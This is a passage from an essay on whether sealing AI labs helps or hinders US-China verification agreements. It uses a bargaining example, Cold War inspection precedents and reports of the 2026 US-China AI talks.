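So once B has hardened, it has a good reason to admit inspectors, as the argument predicts, because it then gets 4.9 instead of 4.2. But this works only if the inspectors learn little that would help A in a conflict. In the example, inspectors who restore detection to about 80 per cent make a deal possible if what they learn raises A's conflict value only to 5.1 and lowers B's only to 4.1. If it raises A's to 5.4, no deal can satisfy both states.

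B would also have done slightly better by never hardening, so it needs some other reason to harden. The obvious one is to prevent theft, which the model leaves out. The split also depends on the model's numbers. If B were less tempted to cheat, A could keep more of the savings and would lose more when the deal collapsed.

A bigger difference from the real world is that the example starts with an agreement, whereas the United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI training. For them, hardening would rule out a future limit that each side could check by spying alone, which might have been the easiest kind to negotiate.

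A government that can no longer see into a rival's labs can also respond without anyone's consent. It can spy harder, race ahead on the assumption that its rival is doing the same, or sabotage the labs. The United States did the first two in the late 1950s while it was still asking for inspection, and a government today would probably try at least one of them before it negotiated.

### Could good security make inspectors safer?

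Hardening may also reduce what inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. In an ordinary software company, where an important idea can leak through a chat at a party, a foreign inspector might learn more from conversations in the canteen than from the usage records. A lab with level 5 security, where even the staff know only part of the work, could take an inspector to one room to examine one set of records and be fairly confident that the inspector had learned nothing else.

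Votkinsk worked like this, since Americans lived beside the plant for years without watching anyone build a missile. In the example above, internal security of this kind might lower A's conflict value from 5.4 to 5.1, which is enough to make a deal possible.

Sealing AI labs may not push governments towards inspection. Inspectors would see a lab's security measures, including the layout of the doors and the guards' routines. Iraq had the same worry about inspections of Saddam's palaces. A hardened lab would also employ a large security staff whose job is to keep foreigners out. The KGB opposed inspection before the Stockholm agreement, and the FBI and the CIA objected to the American proposal for challenge inspections in 1987. A lab's own security department would probably object too.

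Good security also doesn't make governments want an agreement. Soviet missile plants were already closely guarded in 1963, when Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections a year. Security probably matters only when both governments already want a deal and are arguing about how to check it.

### How AI labs differ from missile bases

In 1955 the United States, the stronger and more open country, asked for inspection, and the weaker and more secretive Soviet Union refused. With AI, the leader may be the one that seals its labs. American companies have the most computing power, and the task force on level 5 security wants to harden American labs. Eisenhower had little to lose by offering Open Skies because the United States would have learned more than it revealed. An American president who offered to open the leading AI labs would reveal more than the United States learned, especially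 since some Chinese companies already publish a good deal about their methods. When the United States last faced the prospect of foreign inspectors in its own advanced factories, in 1987, it asked for less inspection.

Most of the secrets belong to companies rather than governments. Gorbachev could order a state factory to admit Americans, but an American president would need a law to make a private lab admit foreign inspectors. Each company would also worry about its American competitors as well as China. Daley points out that cloud providers, chipmakers, export-control officials and intelligence agencies would also have to carry out an agreement, and that each has its own secrets and incentives. Private ownership was already a problem in the INF Treaty talks, where the American proposal for challenge inspections left out privately owned missile plants.

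Domestic regulation might make foreign inspection a little easier, because a lab that already hosts outside evaluators has some practice at deciding what outsiders may see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined American legislation that would place such evaluators inside frontier labs and let the government block risky training. But those evaluators would answer to American law, and a company that trusts them could still refuse to admit inspectors sent by China.

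AI also changes faster than missiles did. Americans believed in the missile gap for about four years, and it took the two powers nearly three more decades to agree on inspecting missile bases. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall to one sixty-fourth in four years. If negotiators took four years to agree on a limit on computation, that limit would allow much more capable AI than it would have when they started. Rapid progress also makes it more dangerous for rivals not to know what each other is doing, because one that notices a breakthrough six months late may have no time to catch up.

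Daley's most serious doubt is whether his scheme for declaring large training runs would work if a lead in AI lasts. The scheme is plausible if both countries expect development to continue, neither thinks a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, and emergency catch-up programmes would cost more than secrecy is worth. But verification, he writes, "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," and a country that expects its lead to become permanent gains nothing by giving warning. The country behind would welcome monitoring, but the leader would have no reason to take part.

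The bargaining example shows how quickly this can happen. If successful arming gave B a permanent monopoly worth the full 10, instead of the 8 assumed there, and nothing else changed, the temptation to cheat would rise from 0.584 to 0.944. B would expect to lose only 0.72 by cheating, even if A were certain to detect every attempt, so no amount of inspection could sustain the deal. In this example, that is true whenever successful arming is worth more than about 8.8.

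Nuclear weapons were different in this respect, at least after the 1960s, because neither power could hope to disarm the other. Neither expected to win the race outright, so agreements to save money or reduce the danger made sense to both. Nobody knows whether AI will produce a similar stalemate. Leaders' beliefs about this may matter more than the truth, because a government that wrongly expects a permanent lead will refuse inspection just as firmly as one that is right.

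### Seal the labs or keep them visible?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American labs need military-grade security before China steals the methods behind their lead. In his view, a secure lead would give the United States time to address the dangers of its own systems, and would let it offer China a deal once China saw that it could not win. This reverses the pressure argument, because the agreement would come from the rival's weakness rather than from the harm that the rival's fear causes the leader.

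The Cold War record gives little support to the idea that sealing AI labs would push governments towards inspection. The Soviet Union refused inspection when it was weak and accepted it after it had caught up. Germany admitted Allied inspectors after 1918, but only because it had lost the war. Advocates of strong security have a better argument about theft. A limit on training runs is much less useful if a state or criminal group can copy the weights of a model that it could not legally have trained. Some tightening of lab security is therefore probably necessary for any agreement to last, whatever effect it has on the chance of reaching one.

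People who doubt that securing labs helps can argue that it would leave both rivals and the public knowing less about them. The AI Frontiers commentary on deterrence warned that rivals already misread each other's AI projects, and better security would leave them with even less information. Anthropic chose to disclose its unreleased Model 2, but a sealed lab could keep such a model secret from the public. A lab could keep out spies and still report honestly to regulators, but outsiders would have fewer ways to check that its reports were honest.

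Sealed labs are also a problem for deterrence by sabotage, which Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). A state cannot deter a project that it cannot see or reach. If both governments relied on such deterrence, each would have some reason to let the other see into its labs, either by tolerating some spying or by agreeing to inspections. The 1972 promise not to interfere with satellites is a precedent for tolerated spying. Unlike a satellite, however, a spy who can follow a lab's progress may also be able to steal its methods. Inspection is therefore the more natural solution, if the two sides can design it to reveal little.

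Panda and McKeon focus more on how an agreement would work. They distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI tend to confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear material isn't going into weapons. Arms control verification checks whether rival governments are complying with an agreement, and can range from intrusive measures like those in the INF Treaty to remote sensors that detect nuclear tests. A scheme for checking how one country's companies use their chips may not work for two governments that suspect each other of cheating.

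Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expect the same for AI. They still want technical work to begin now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. This is reasonable advice, since governments that suddenly want a deal will have little time to invent the checks. American and Soviet scientists did similar work in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in two Joint Verification Experiments, two years before their governments ratified the test treaties of 1974 and 1976. Daley points out that opponents of a test ban argued as if a state could easily muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a very large cavity, though this depended on doubtful assumptions about geology and construction. He warns that opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat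 every imaginable way of hiding chips as easy, so he wants experts to test such claims before politicians argue about them.

A group of Chinese and Western researchers has begun some of this work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), dated 24 November 2026, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. It presents three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, as complementary. It cautions that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. In 1986 Soviet and American seismologists also moved ahead of their diplomats, but Gorbachev decided how far inspection would go.

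### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about inspecting it. Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold official talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* listed access and verification among the concerns that could upset the talks, while the two countries compete over chips, talent and military uses. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised both sides not to attempt an arms control deal. It recommended that technical experts exchange good practice on shared problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls.

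The first round took place in September during the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the governments announced a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' statements on AI, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits", but neither passage mentions verification.

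An incident channel is useful even without verification. If an AI system breaks into a foreign network by accident, a quick call may stop the other government from treating it as an attack. The channel would be more valuable if labs were sealed, because each government would then depend more on what the other chose to tell it. That dependence is also why the channel can't replace inspection, since a government that wants to hide an accident can choose not to call.

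A second round of talks was due in November. Bessent said on the 10th that they would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced a date or said who would staff the incident channel or how serious an incident had to be to use it, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two sides might start by exchanging technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The 1951 CIA analysts wanted roughly the same thing when they proposed letting inspectors check little besides numbers and sizes.

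Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, Trump rejected global rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

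Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's account of his remarks contains nothing about how either country would check this, and a week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Compliance would be very hard to check from outside, because satellite images can show bombers taking off but not whether an officer weighed the decision or just approved a computer's recommendation. The 1963 test ban left out the explosions that nobody could check without inspectors, whereas the Shenzhen understanding covers something that neither side can observe.

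Washington can also slow China down without an agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers use by renting computing power abroad. Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks it can hold its lead this way has little reason to invite inspectors. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.
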